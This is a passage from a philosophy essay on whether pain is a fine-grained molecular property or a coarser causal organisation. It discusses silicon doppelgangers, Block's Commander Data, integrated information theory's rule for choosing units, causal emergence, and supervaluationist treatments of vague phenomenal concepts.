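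Another reply is that behaviour is only the starting point. People first judged temperature by touch, then built thermometers that matched touch in clear cases and corrected it in others. Researchers might likewise develop a brain measure that matches reports in healthy adults, then use it where reports are missing. Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, discusses this kind of refinement and doubts that it can clearly solve the problem. When the question is which grain to choose, researchers could build one meter for P and another for S. The two would give the same readings for every healthy adult but different readings for the doppelganger, so agreement with reports couldn't show which meter to trust.

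Even if Molyneux's proof succeeds, it doesn't show that all theories are equally good. Evidence can rule out many of a theory's rivals even if it can't rule out all of them. Scientists in other fields also reject rivals that fit the data, for example because they are needlessly complicated, and his assumption about behaviour doesn't prevent consciousness researchers from doing the same.

### Could partial differences narrow the range?

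Real cases rarely involve a perfect copy in another material, but smaller differences can also be informative. People vary in their receptors, their neural connections and the brain areas they use for a task. If someone who lacks a certain receptor reports pain, and we believe her, pain in general isn't the activity of that receptor. Researchers can make the same comparison within one person by blocking the receptor with a drug, though drugs seldom block every receptor of a given kind.

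Surgeons might one day gradually replace the neurons in a patient's pain circuits with artificial parts. If those parts interacted with the rest of her brain just as the neurons did, her reports wouldn't change at any stage. If she could switch between the artificial circuit and her own, she would say that they felt the same, because switching wouldn't change anything that influences her speech. She wouldn't notice a change either, if noticing is also part of the causal organisation that the artificial circuit preserves.

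If the device failed and people with silicon circuits always said their pain had gone, researchers would conclude that the silicon hadn't reproduced the organisation behind human reports of pain. They might learn that this organisation needs calcium ions or dendrites, but they would still have no case of S without P, because the failed device would have neither.

Connecting two brains would not give direct access to another being's experience. Suppose a cable joined the silicon doppelganger's pain system to an ordinary woman's brain, and she felt pain when someone pricked the doppelganger. Her own brain would have both P and S, so the signal that caused her pain could have come from a being in pain or from one that felt nothing.

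If she felt nothing, that wouldn't settle the matter either. In *Reply to Stanislas Dehaene*, Harris imagines a friend applying current to part of Harris's brain. If Harris felt nothing, he couldn't conclude that the stimulated neurons had no experience of their own. A split-brain patient's talking left hemisphere might likewise find no sign of experiences in the right. A link could provide stronger evidence only if we knew that it joined two experiences into one, which would require knowing which physical property unites them.

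### What the existing data exclude

If we trust people's reports, some of the molecular proposals are too specific. The drug experiments count against identifying consciousness with normal levels of serotonin 2A or NMDA-receptor activity. People with slightly different proteins and connections report pain, so pain in general can't require any one person's exact proteins and connections.

Other proposals are too coarse. The firing of layer 5 cells is probably not enough for consciousness, and local gamma activity is probably not enough for seeing a word. These exclusions are less secure because they assume that people or animals who didn't report an experience didn't have one.

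The pain of the woman with the stubbed toe could still be a molecular process, described loosely enough to allow for differences between people. It could be the activity of living neurons that cause one another to fire, or signalling that alternates between electrical and chemical forms. It could also be the computation these processes carry out, or perhaps the electromagnetic field they produce. As far as anyone knows, suitable versions of all these candidates are present whenever a human reports pain and absent whenever one sincerely denies it.

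Further research could make each theory more precise without showing which is correct. If neuroscientists found that pain requires a particular loop between the thalamus and the cortex, a molecular theorist could identify pain with the molecular events in that loop, and a functionalist could identify it with what the loop computes.

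## Can causal or explanatory principles decide where correlation cannot?

When two theories fit the same data, scientists can still ask which explains more, which is simpler and which identifies the causes correctly. Without experimenting on a silicon doppelganger, an identity theorist might use the same principles to choose between S, the causal organisation behind reports of pain, and P, the molecular process that guarantees S in humans.

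### Why we accept that water is H2O

In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002), Block explains why we think water is H2O rather than something that merely accompanies H2O. If water is H2O, temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules and freezing is the formation of a lattice, we can explain why ice floats. The oxygen atom in each molecule attracts hydrogen atoms in neighbouring molecules, but in warm water the molecules move too fast for these bonds to last. As the water cools, the bonds hold and the molecules settle into an open lattice, which is less dense than the liquid.

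All this chemistry is compatible with water and H2O being two things that always occur together. But then it would explain only why something that accompanies ice floats on something that accompanies water, not why ice floats on water. We would also have to explain why the two always occur together, which needs no explanation if they are the same thing. Block concludes that we accept such identities by inference to the best explanation, which means believing the hypothesis that would best explain the facts.

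Block uses this standard to reject two accounts of pain. One is a list, such as "pain is the human state or the android's state". He compares it to defining freezing as "forming a lattice or hardening as glass does". We could use that definition to include molten glass, which hardens without forming a lattice, but the two processes are so different that we prefer to explain them separately.

The other account identifies pain with its everyday role, such as making people wince and say "ouch". This role might explain why someone in pain says "ouch", but if psychologists discovered that pain also makes sounds seem higher in pitch, it wouldn't explain that. It would be odd if the familiar effects of pain had a different kind of explanation from the rest. S avoids this problem because it includes the detailed causes and effects that science discovers, and so does P.

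### Does any grain explain more?

To compare S and P, we need facts about experience for them to explain. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, list several. Red looks more like orange than like blue. We seem to perceive a world from a particular point of view. People also make judgments about their experiences, including that experience is hard to explain.

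Integrated information theory tries to explain a few such facts. The visual field seems spread out in space, and any region of it overlaps with others. In a grid of units that each connect to their neighbours, groups of adjacent units overlap in the same pattern. Supporters of the theory argue that this is why activity in grid-like parts of the cortex feels spatial. They attribute the feeling that time flows to a chain of units whose connections all run in one direction. According to the paper *Integrated information theory*, none of the other major theories has developed accounts of these features.

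If these explanations are right, they favour structure over material. They depend on how the units are connected, not on the chemistry of glutamate receptors, so they would work equally well for a grid made of neurons, larger groups of cells or suitable silicon circuits.

A defender of P can accept these explanations, because a brain with P has the same grid. She can add that they explain why an experience seems spatial but not why there is any experience, and that the chemistry matters to the second question. But she cannot explain how the chemistry would make the difference, and a defender of S cannot explain why the organisation would be enough. Thorat and Chopra, who take functionalism as their working hypothesis, admit a similar gap. They find that awareness of something is most clearly linked to better control of attention, but say such findings "constrain rather than explain consciousness".

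Simplicity might still favour S, but Kriegel doubts that this kind of simplicity is a guide to truth. He contrasts it with a good argument from biology. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, which is more likely if the tailbone evolved once in a common ancestor than if it evolved twice. If two independent events have probabilities of 70 and 50 per cent, the probability of both is only 35 per cent. The biological argument depends on the number of events, whereas physicalists who call their theory simpler than dualism are counting kinds of thing. Kriegel sees no clear reason why a world with fewer kinds should be more probable.

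Kriegel discusses whether brain activity causes experience or constitutes it. Simplicity helps even less in choosing a grain, because defenders of S and P agree about every event and every physical property in a human brain. They disagree only about which property is pain, so neither side posits anything that the other doesn't.

### The pigeon that pecks at red

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, so it should include what the effect needs and leave out detail that makes no difference. He imagined a pigeon called Sophie that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. She is shown a scarlet triangle, and she pecks. The triangle's scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, but it wasn't necessary, since she would also have pecked at a crimson one. The fact that it was coloured was necessary but not enough, since she would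 have ignored a blue one. Yablo concluded that she pecked because the triangle was red.

The same reasoning seems to favour coarse properties in the brain. When the woman with the stubbed toe says that it hurts, she has both P and S. She would still have said so if a few ions had passed through different channels, or if her pain circuits had been made of silicon with the same causal organisation. P is therefore like scarlet and S is like red. If pain is whatever causes people to say that they are in pain, proportionality suggests that pain is S. The argument doesn't require deciding first whether the silicon doppelganger is telling the truth.

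However, the proportional cause depends on which effect we choose. If Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet, scarlet would have been the proportional cause. Pain affects people's heart rate and hormone levels as well as their speech. A property much coarser than S might be enough to make the woman say "ouch", while the exact timing of her next heartbeat might depend on details close to P. Proportionality could therefore pick out a different property for each effect, and pain can't be identical to all of them.

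Explaining behaviour is also different from saying what an experience is. Sophie presumably sees the exact shade of the triangle, although any red would have made her peck. If so, her experience is more specific than her pecking requires, and the woman's pain might likewise be more specific than her report requires.

Block gives an example that supports this reply. Two computers perform the same computations, one using electricity and the other using a fluid. The fluid causes the hydraulic computer's output, even though the electronic computer produces the same output without fluid. The proportional cause is the computational state that the two machines share, but this doesn't make the fluid a computational state. Likewise, pain could be P and could cause the woman's report, even if a being without pain could give the same report.

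This reply implies that if pain is P, the woman's report depends on her pain only through S, which she could have had without being in pain. In that case, she would still have said that her toe hurt. A defender of P can point out that in humans S never occurs without P, so human reports are still reliable. But someone who thinks that the hurting itself should affect what she says has a reason to prefer S.

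### Causal power in bits

Integrated information theory holds that experience belongs to the level of description at which a system has the most causal power over itself. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) uses a measure called effective information to argue that a coarser description can have more causal power than a more detailed one, even though it leaves things out.

Effective information is how much a system's present state tells us about its next state, if we set the system to each of its possible states equally often. Suppose there are n states and p(i→j) is the chance that state i leads to state j. Let q(j) be the average of these chances over all the starting states. Then

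EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i→j) log₂[p(i→j) / q(j)]

A simple version of Hoel's main example has four states. Each of the first three leads at random to any of the three, and the fourth always leads back to itself. All four values of q are 1/4.

| Present state | Next state | Information about the next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B or C, with equal chances | log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits |
| B | A, B or C, with equal chances | 0.415 bits |
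| C | A, B or C, with equal chances | 0.415 bits |
| D | D | log₂ 4, or 2 bits |

The average is about 0.81 bits. If we group A, B and C into a single state called "moving", the system has only two states, and each always leads to itself. The present state then determines which of two equally likely states will follow, which gives exactly 1 bit. Hoel calls this gain "causal emergence". If seven states mix at random instead of three, the detailed description gives just over half a bit, while the grouped description still gives 1.

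Hoel thinks neuroscientists already group states in this way, since the term "action potential" covers many different patterns of open ion channels. But grouping states doesn't always raise effective information. If we group A with B and C with D, it falls to 0.08 bits. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives a similar example, in which one way of grouping a network's states raises the measure from 1.15 to 1.55 bits and another lowers it to 0.18.

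Grouping probably doesn't give a system any extra causal power, because the apparent gain comes from how often we use each state in the test. We set the system to D a quarter of the time in the detailed description, but half the time in the grouped one. If we also used D half the time in the detailed description, and divided the other half equally among A, B and C, the detailed description would score 1 bit too.

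Grouping can also hide real differences. In another of Hoel's examples, seven states each behave somewhat differently, yet treating them as one still raises effective information. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports the criticism that choosing a description by this measure lets distortions in the description obscure the system it describes. If an experience depended on the differences between those seven states, the highest-scoring description would omit them.

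### Intrinsic units

Integrated information theory uses system integrated information (φs), rather than effective information, to choose the grain. φs is related to the theory's better-known quantity Φ. To calculate it, one works out how strongly the system's present state constrains its own previous and next states. One then divides the system into parts in the way that loses the least of this constraint, and measures how much is lost. A system that can be divided into independent parts has a φs of zero.

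*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) says that the units of experience could in principle be brain regions, neurons, molecules or even quarks. The right ones are those that give the whole system the highest φs. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2024) explains how to compare candidate units. A group of parts counts as one unit only if it has a higher φs than any system made from some of those parts. In one example, two parts each score 0.024 alone but only 0.005 together because the connection between them is very weak, so they can't form a unit.

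In their simplest example of a coarser description having a higher φs than a finer one, the system has two parts, both off. If both were on, each would have a 95 per cent chance of being on at the next step. Otherwise the chance is only 5 or 6 per cent. The system has a φs of 0.005 when treated as two separate units, and 0.788 when treated as one unit that counts as on only when both parts are on. By the theory's rule, the coarser description is therefore the right one.

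A later change to the measure reversed this result. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) argue that a system must also have alternatives open to it, and that a fully deterministic system has none. They therefore capped φs according to how unpredictable the system is. In the example, the combined unit stays off about 99.7 per cent of the time, so its φs can be no more than about 0.004, and the two separate units score higher. The combined unit scores higher again if the 5 per cent chance is raised above 9.6 per cent. The new measure also implies that a perfectly deterministic machine has no integrated information.

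The revision didn't change the parts or their connections, so we can't use the rule to determine which grain matters until we know which measure is right. Mayner and colleagues changed the measure to fit the theory's principles better, not to fit new data about experience.

Nobody has applied the rule to a brain either. Marshall and colleagues say it can serve only as a rough guide in practice, because applying it fully would require complete knowledge of how a system's smallest parts affect one another. For illustration, they suppose that the units are minicolumns, narrow columns of neurons in the cortex, whose states last about 30 milliseconds. Changing the timing of some spikes would then alter experience only if it switched a minicolumn from one state to the other. *Integrated information theory* raises the deeper problem that Φ isn't well defined for real physical systems and that nobody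 has ever computed it for one.

### Do the axioms support the rule?

Supporters of the theory derive the rule from axioms that they take to be true of every conceivable experience. According to one axiom, called exclusion, an experience is definite. When you see a room, you don't have a second experience at the same time with slightly more or less in it. They infer that the physical basis of an experience must have definite units. They then add a principle of maximal existence, according to which the candidate that really exists is the one that exists most, as measured by φs.

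Each step is open to objection. The philosopher Tim Bayne argued in 2018 that some of the axioms aren't self-evident and that others are too weak to constrain a theory. Even *Integrated information theory*, a largely sympathetic paper, says that the exclusion axiom is a reasonable assumption but isn't obvious from introspection. And if experience is definite, that doesn't tell us which property it is, since a particular molecular process is as definite as a particular pattern of activity in minicolumns. Only the principle of maximal existence favours one over the other, and we don't learn that principle by attending to our experiences.

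One could instead defend the rule about grain by its results, but neither the Cogitate experiment nor the brain measure that the theory inspired tests it. That measure, the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, reliably falls in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, but other theories can explain this too.

The rule also means that the silicon doppelganger might not share our pain, even though the theory doesn't require any particular material. A grain wins only if it beats every finer and coarser grain in the same system. Suppose that neurons are the winning units in a human brain, and that the doppelganger copies our organisation only down to the level of neurons. The parts inside its artificial neurons might be so strongly integrated that a finer grain wins. The doppelganger would then have different units from us, and either a different experience or several separate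 ones, even though its artificial neurons affect one another just as ours do.

### What can distant animals show?

Being conscious can't be any property that a conscious animal lacks, so the less a conscious animal resembles us, the more properties we can rule out. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* (2026), point out that molluscs, including octopuses, use a partly different set of neuropeptides from vertebrates. Many mollusc neurons also have branches that both send and receive signals, whereas ours have separate axons and dendrites. If octopuses are conscious, being conscious doesn't require our exact neuropeptides and probably doesn't require a sharp division between axons and dendrites.

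It is unclear how we know that octopuses are conscious. Block argues that any science of consciousness starts from humans and animals with similar brains. To extend it to creatures without the relevant physical properties, we would already have to know whether they were conscious.

Judging by behaviour, as we usually do with strangers, will not satisfy a theorist who thinks that experience is a fine-grained property. Such a theorist will say that an octopus can avoid injury without having that property, and so without feeling anything. We could instead judge by physical similarity. Brian McLaughlin, in a reply that Block discusses, observes that we are confident that babies and paralysed people with severe dementia have experiences, although they function very differently from us. He thinks we are confident because their brains are similar to ours. But to extend this reasoning to octopuses,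 we have to assume that the similarities between their neurons and ours matter more than the differences.

Comparisons between species can still be useful. Someone who is surer that octopuses feel pain than that any theory of pain is correct can reasonably reject a theory that excludes them. Similarly, we reject the idea that pain is one person's exact molecular pattern because we are confident that other people feel pain too. The argument is weaker for octopuses because we are less sure that they feel pain, and weaker still for insects and jellyfish.

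Comparing animals also can't show whether consciousness requires life's usual chemistry, because all animals on Earth share that chemistry. Block's argument from comb jellies has a similar limitation.

### The Copernican argument

Pober and Schwitzgebel try to get around this limit by considering life elsewhere. They first estimate how many species in the universe pursue complex goals, communicate and cooperate about as well as humans do. In one survey, the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over its lifetime. Pober and Schwitzgebel assume only one per billion galaxies, which gives about a thousand across the roughly trillion galaxies in the observable universe.

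Next, they argue that these species differ in their basic chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from 20 amino acids, but researchers have found thousands of other sets that seem to work as well by certain measures. In clouds of sulphuric acid like those on Venus, silicon forms many more stable compounds than it does in water, so organisms there might use it alongside carbon. Life with a backbone of silicon instead of carbon is "almost certainly impossible", according to a review they cite. Papineau's silicon doppelganger is therefore unlikely to have evolved anywhere, though his argument requires only that we can imagine it.

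Their third premise is that some of the species with a different chemistry are conscious. They base this on the Copernican principle in cosmology, that we should assume our place in the universe isn't special unless we have evidence that it is. They likewise assume that being conscious doesn't make us special among species with sophisticated behaviour. If only 2 per cent of such species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be one of them, but 20 per cent would be less surprising. They therefore suppose that at least 200 of the thousand are conscious.

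All 200 could still share our chemistry. Pober and Schwitzgebel think this is unlikely, partly because conscious species should differ from unconscious ones in some important ability, and they see no reason why every species with a different chemistry should lack such an ability.

Someone who thinks experience is a fine-grained property will reject this step, because a difference in chemistry could then remove experience and leave every ability intact. The argument also compares us with species that behave as we do. If we compare ourselves with species that share our chemistry, we could be typical even if only those species were conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel need a reason to group species by behaviour, and a defender of P won't accept that behaviour is what matters.

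The appeal to luck is questionable too. Only conscious beings can wonder whether they are lucky to be conscious, just as people can only find themselves on a planet where people can live. We would find ourselves conscious whether 2 per cent or 90 per cent of sophisticated species were conscious, so we may not be able to infer much about the others from our own case.

Pober and Schwitzgebel can answer that they offer the principle only as a starting assumption, which they would give up if evidence counted against it. They don't claim to know that any particular species is conscious. This is fair, and a defender of P does have to explain why one chemistry among many should matter. But a starting assumption can't refute her theory, and it is hard to see what evidence could later confirm the assumption, since an alien's reports would be no more decisive than the doppelganger's.

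The conclusion also covers only whether a being is conscious at all, not whether its experience is humanlike. Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with Cao, Godfrey-Smith and Block that a silicon chip probably couldn't do everything a neuron does. For example, neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through their membranes. Pober and Schwitzgebel therefore accept that humanlike experience might need a body chemistry very like ours.

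Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that a material can't support consciousness until we have a reason to believe it can, and that their argument gives no such reason for today's chips. Schwitzgebel is more open to conscious chips, provided they can support equally sophisticated behaviour.

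## Is there always a fact about which property experience is?

Human data fit "pain is P" and "pain is S" equally well, and explanatory principles don't clearly favour either. Block thinks that in such cases there may be a fact about which beings have experiences, even if we have no idea how to establish it. Papineau thinks our concept of pain is too vague for there to be a fact about whether a being with only one of the two properties is in pain.

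### Commander Data

Block discusses Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, and supposes that his brain is made of silicon chips. Data matches us in the causes and effects of mental states that common sense recognises. For example, injury makes him say "ouch" and pull away. But he needn't match us in anything that only psychologists or neuroscientists know about. Data has neither P nor S, our detailed causal organisation, so he has less in common with us than Papineau's silicon doppelganger, which has S.

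Data's behaviour gives us a reason to think he is conscious, but Block argues that further discoveries could cancel that reason. Suppose we found that the state that makes Data wince is one that, in us, only regulates the pituitary gland and is never felt. Our reason would then be weaker, although Data would behave just as before. To rule out such discoveries, Block stipulates that whatever the mechanisms behind Data's apparent experiences share with our brains, they also share with mindless things such as toasters.

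Block also denies that having a silicon brain is a good enough reason to believe that Data feels nothing. He concludes that we lack evidence either way and don't even know what such evidence would be like. He calls Data's consciousness "meta-inaccessible", a term the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin suggested. By contrast, we may never learn what colour a certain dinosaur was, but we know preserved pigment would be evidence.

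We could test Data against the laws of human experience, but failing the test would not show that he lacks experiences. In all our senses, the perceived strength of a stimulus is proportional to its physical strength raised to some power. If the power for brightness is one third, a light must become eight times as strong to look twice as bright. If Data's judgments didn't follow any such law, that might be because he has no experiences, or because the law describes human neurons rather than experience itself. We couldn't tell which without already knowing whether Data was conscious.

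Block calls the resulting tension the "harder problem" of consciousness. A physicalist expects conscious beings to share some physical property, and the only kind we could have good reason to accept is one that Data lacks. So she should assume by default that he isn't conscious. But Block rejects the everyday role and disjunctive properties only because they explain pain poorly. Pain could still be either, and Data could then feel it. Kim denied that disjunctive properties are scientific kinds, but Block makes an exception for experience, because if two beings both feel something, they really are alike.

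He also gives a reason to take Data's consciousness seriously. If someone asks Data whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow, he answers as we do. We answer by drawing on a complex set of similarities among colour experiences, so Data must have internal states related in a similar pattern.

### Is a different brain a reason for doubt?

McLaughlin thinks we should conclude that Data isn't conscious. In 2001 he argued that other people's behaviour is evidence of experience because it suggests that they are physically like us. Once we know what Data is made of, his behaviour is no longer evidence that he has a brain like ours. McLaughlin also traces our confidence that babies have experiences to the likeness between their brains and ours. If a robot baby behaved just like a human one, its behaviour would give us little reason to think it felt anything.

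Block agrees that physical likeness is important evidence about other people, but denies that it is our only evidence. We also infer similar causes from similar behaviour, and the shared cause could be experience itself, whatever its physical basis. Behaviour can also reveal internal organisation. In the nineteenth century, people noticed that some colours look both red and yellow but none looks both red and green. Theorists worked out from such observations that colour vision uses opposing pairs of colours, before anyone had found the relevant cells.

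McLaughlin returned to the subject in *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, a 2019 collection edited by Adam Pautz and Daniel Stoljar. He argues that we could extend our own case to Data's only if experience were the everyday role, and that it isn't, because people can have experiences that don't play that role. For example, a paralysed patient who wakes during surgery may feel pain but be unable to react. Ian Phillips, reviewing the collection, replies that such pain can still have wide-ranging effects on the patient's mind. It is less clear what is felt in cases with fewer effects, such as that of a newborn whose autonomic nervous system has shut down.

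Hohwy (2004), in *Evidence, Explanation, and Experience*, argues that Block is too pessimistic and begs the question, and that inference to the best explanation could lead us to discover consciousness in a physically different creature. Astronomers discovered Neptune in a similar way, by asking what would best explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Perhaps the best explanation of Data's judgments about colour is that he sees colours. But astronomers could use the Neptune hypothesis to work out where to point their telescopes, whereas it is unclear what the hypothesis about Data predicts beyond what his circuits already explain. Hohwy's reply works better against Block's claim that we can't even conceive of relevant evidence, though Block himself allows that we may one day be able to conceive of it.

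Data's origins might also be relevant. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, apply their Copernican argument to aliens but treat robots differently. If engineers designed a robot to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, that aim explains the signs, so they are poor evidence of experience. Block doesn't say what Data's designer intended. If we learned that the aim was imitation, we would have less reason to think Data conscious, but this wouldn't show that he feels nothing.

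### Two concepts of one pain

In Papineau's account, a phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience that we form by having the experience or imagining it. Papineau compares this to quotation. To refer to the word "cat", we can put the word itself between quotation marks. Similarly, the woman with the stubbed toe can attend to her pain and think "that feeling", and the feeling is then part of her thought. She can also use what Papineau calls a material concept, and think of the same feeling as a brain process or as whatever makes her limp.

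Physicalists use this distinction to answer an objection from Frank Jackson. Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn a new fact, which suggests that the physical facts are incomplete. Block replies that Mary acquires a new concept of a property she already knew about.

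Papineau also uses phenomenal concepts to explain why the mind seems non-physical. Describing a brain process doesn't involve having the feeling, so the description seems to leave the feeling out. We then imagine that the feeling is something extra.

But thinking "that feeling" doesn't specify which of the woman's properties she means. Papineau holds that a phenomenal concept refers to whatever it tracks in human beings, and that the concept of pain tracks P and S equally well because ordinary people in pain always have both. So he thinks nothing makes the concept refer to one rather than the other. He agrees that a question can have an answer that nobody can discover, so his argument depends on his theory of how concepts refer, not just on our failure to find an answer.

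### Whale oil and beer

Block and Papineau discuss a traditional Inuit word for whale oil. Suppose traders introduce a petroleum product that looks and works just like whale oil. The word applies to the new product if it refers to anything with a certain appearance and use, but not if it refers to a substance with a certain chemistry. Speakers never needed to choose between these meanings, so there may be no fact about which is right.

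In *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*, Mole gives the example of a multinational that buys Jones's Brewery and moves production to another site. We could know everything about how the company makes the new beer and still find no answer to whether it is the same beer. Yet before the takeover, people who said "This is Jones's beer" were definitely right.

Papineau thinks "pain" works the same way. The woman with the stubbed toe is definitely in pain, because she has both P and S. The doppelganger has only S, and our past use of the word doesn't settle whether that is enough to count as pain. "Pain" is vague about which kind of property it refers to, whereas "bald" is vague because it has no sharp cutoff.

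Block replies that inventing a word could settle the question about oil, but not the question about pain. If we define "oily stuff" as anything with the appearance and use of whale oil, the petroleum product is oily stuff. But if we decide to call a being "conscious" only if it has P, we can still wonder whether Data's state when he says "ouch" feels the same as ours. Papineau answers that we wonder about this only because we imagine pain as something over and above P and S. On his view, we are like someone who knows the petroleum product's chemistry, appearance and uses but still asks whether it is really whale oil.

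In *Thinking About Consciousness*, Papineau tries to explain this illusion. Jerry Fodor objects in the *London Review of Books* that the sense of a difference between mind and brain persists even after we hear the explanation. Papineau can reply that illusions often persist. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions still look unequal after we measure them.

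### Can pain be physical if no physical property is definitely pain?

According to Mole, José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2004 that Papineau contradicts himself. If pain is identical to a physical property, then "pain" refers to that property and should definitely refer to it. But Papineau says there is no property that "pain" definitely refers to.

Mole defends Papineau with supervaluationism, a theory of vague language. A precisification is an acceptable way of making a vague word precise. According to supervaluationists, a sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. The table assumes that "pain" has two precisifications.

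| Sentence | If "pain" means P | If "pain" means S | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain is a physical property | True | True | True |
| Pain is P | True | False | Indeterminate |
| Pain is S | False | True | Indeterminate |
| The woman with the stubbed toe is in pain | True | True | True |
| The doppelganger is in pain | False | True | Indeterminate |
| The doppelganger is in pain or it isn't | True | True | True |

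Pain is therefore a physical property, although no particular property is definitely pain. Bermúdez's argument fails at the step from "some physical property is pain" to "some particular physical property is definitely pain."

It may seem odd that "some property is pain" can be true when "pain is P" and "pain is S" are both indeterminate. Mole points out that supervaluationists already accept something similar about heaps. If we keep removing grains from a heap, eventually it is no longer a heap. Each precisification of "heap" sets a minimum number of grains, so it is true that there is a minimum, but no particular number is definitely the minimum. Someone who rejects supervaluationism in general could still say that "pain" refers to a physical property on every acceptable precisification.

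Mole shows that Papineau's position is consistent, but an identity theorist who accepts it has to stop looking for a single property that is pain. Mole also assumes that both precisifications are acceptable. Block would say that one of them might be wrong, because perhaps only one of the two properties is what hurts.

### Either it feels something or it doesn't

Many people think that a being must either feel something or feel nothing. A supervaluationist can accept this sentence, for the same reason that the last row of the table is true. But people who say it usually also mean that one of the two options is definitely true, and Papineau denies this about the doppelganger.

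His view is easier to accept for pain than for consciousness in general. People who take morphine sometimes say that they still feel pain but no longer mind it, and Mole thinks it is indeterminate whether "pain" applies to this state. Papineau says there is a definite fact about how the doppelganger feels, but it is vague whether its state is similar enough to human pain for our word "pain" to apply.

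He says the same about being conscious at all. He doubts that "like something to be" sharply divides cats, fish, slugs, plants and stones. But a stone is also definitely in whatever state it is in, so saying the doppelganger "definitely feels as it does" may not imply that it feels anything. We can imagine a very faint feeling or one unlike any of ours, but it is hard to imagine a state that is neither a feeling nor the absence of one.

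Balog argues in *Hard, Harder, Hardest* that Papineau's view leads to denying experience. If the doppelganger's experience is definite, so is the woman's, and "pain" refers to that definite state. P and S are different properties, so at most one of them can be that state. Papineau could use Mole's reply here too. On each way of making "pain" precise, the word refers to a definite property that the woman has, so it is definitely true that she is in pain.

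Balog thinks "pain" refers to one property because of how introspection works. We can attend to an experience in introspection, but not to a brain state that isn't an experience. If pain is P, for example, the woman attends to P when she thinks "that feeling". But P and S are both present when she thinks this, and Balog's account selects P rather than S only if we assume that P is the experience. Balog shows how a concept could refer to one property even though nobody could tell from outside which one it was, but not that there is a fact about which property is the experience.

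Insisting that consciousness is all or nothing may also create a problem for an identity theorist. Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp, and correctly so, then common versions of the identity theory are false. This is plausible because brain processes rarely start or stop at a precise point. But an identity theorist can accept borderline cases of consciousness without accepting Papineau's view, as Block does when he suggests that a fish might be a borderline case.

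Questions about one's own future are a harder case for Papineau. Before his patient receives her silicon pain device, she might ask whether pinpricks will still hurt. Papineau has to say that there is no definite answer, however much she knows about the device. This is hard to believe, because she seems to be asking what will happen to her rather than how to use a word. Papineau's theory predicts that we will feel sure there is an answer, so this doesn't refute it, but it is a good reason to hesitate before accepting it.

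### Caloric, stars and consciousness

Brown and Papineau argue in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter* that this kind of vagueness is common. They discuss a dispute between two groups who agree that everything in the world is physical. Illusionists think a state would have to be non-physical to count as conscious, so they conclude that there are no conscious states. Other physicalists, including Papineau, think that conscious states exist and are physical.

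Brown and Papineau compare the dispute to two episodes in the history of science. When nineteenth-century physicists learned that no fluid flows from hot things to cold ones, they concluded that caloric, the supposed fluid, didn't exist. But astronomers still believed in stars after learning that stars weren't attached to celestial spheres. Brown and Papineau think that either group could reasonably have made the other choice. For instance, the physicists could have said that caloric had turned out to be a form of energy. Earlier scientists had no reason to decide whether "caloric" had to mean a fluid, because they thought caloric was one. Similarly, people who assumed that experiences were non-physical had no reason to decide whether "conscious" had to mean something non-physical.

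The same explanation could apply to P and S. As long as everything we call pain involves both, we don't need to decide which one the word "pain" requires. This makes Papineau's vagueness thesis seem less like a way to avoid one awkward question. But Brown and Papineau's argument doesn't show that it is vague whether the doppelganger is conscious. They say themselves that it doesn't imply vagueness about whether cats are conscious.

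They also point out that we can often ask the question that matters without using the vague term. Instead of asking whether people have free will, we can ask whether to blame them for choices that physical laws govern. Likewise, we could ask how to treat a being that has S but not P without first deciding whether it is in pain.

### Does it matter which property pain is?

Schwitzgebel says in *AI Mimics and AI Children* that we care intensely whether a robot or an earthworm feels anything, and that the answer makes all the difference to how we value it. If the doppelganger feels nothing, pricking it may be no worse than puncturing a tyre.

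In his chapter in *Blockheads! Essays on Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Geoffrey Lee asks how significant consciousness is. The competition between P and S is one reason to ask this. If Papineau is right, deciding to use "pain" only for P can't make the doppelganger's state matter any less. We would have to ask what we care about in pain. The doppelganger's state distracts it, makes it try to escape and makes it avoid similar injuries, just as pain does in us. The doppelganger lacks carbon chemistry, which few people value for its own sake.

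One could conclude that the doppelganger deserves the same concern as a person in pain, or that consciousness matters less than we thought, since a being can have nearly everything that mattered about consciousness without definitely being conscious. In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) goes further and argues that consciousness probably has no significant role in ethics. He replies to Leonard Dung, who defends the view that a being's moral status depends on whether it is sentient.

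Block's 2002 paper suggests a reply. P and S may be similar physical properties, but if only P is an experience, a being with S alone isn't nearly in pain and may feel nothing at all. The doppelganger's distress would then have the usual causes and effects of pain but wouldn't hurt, and the hurting is what most of us care about.

Suppose the doppelganger needs surgery and there is a cheap anaesthetic that would suppress S. Someone who agrees with Block should probably use it, because the doppelganger might otherwise be in pain. Someone who agrees with Papineau might also use it, but only because she thinks S matters in itself, whether or not we call it pain. They might disagree if there were only one dose and a human patient needed it too. The person who agrees with Block has a reason to give it to the human, who would certainly feel pain without it. The person who agrees with Papineau has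 to decide whether human chemistry gives the human a stronger claim.
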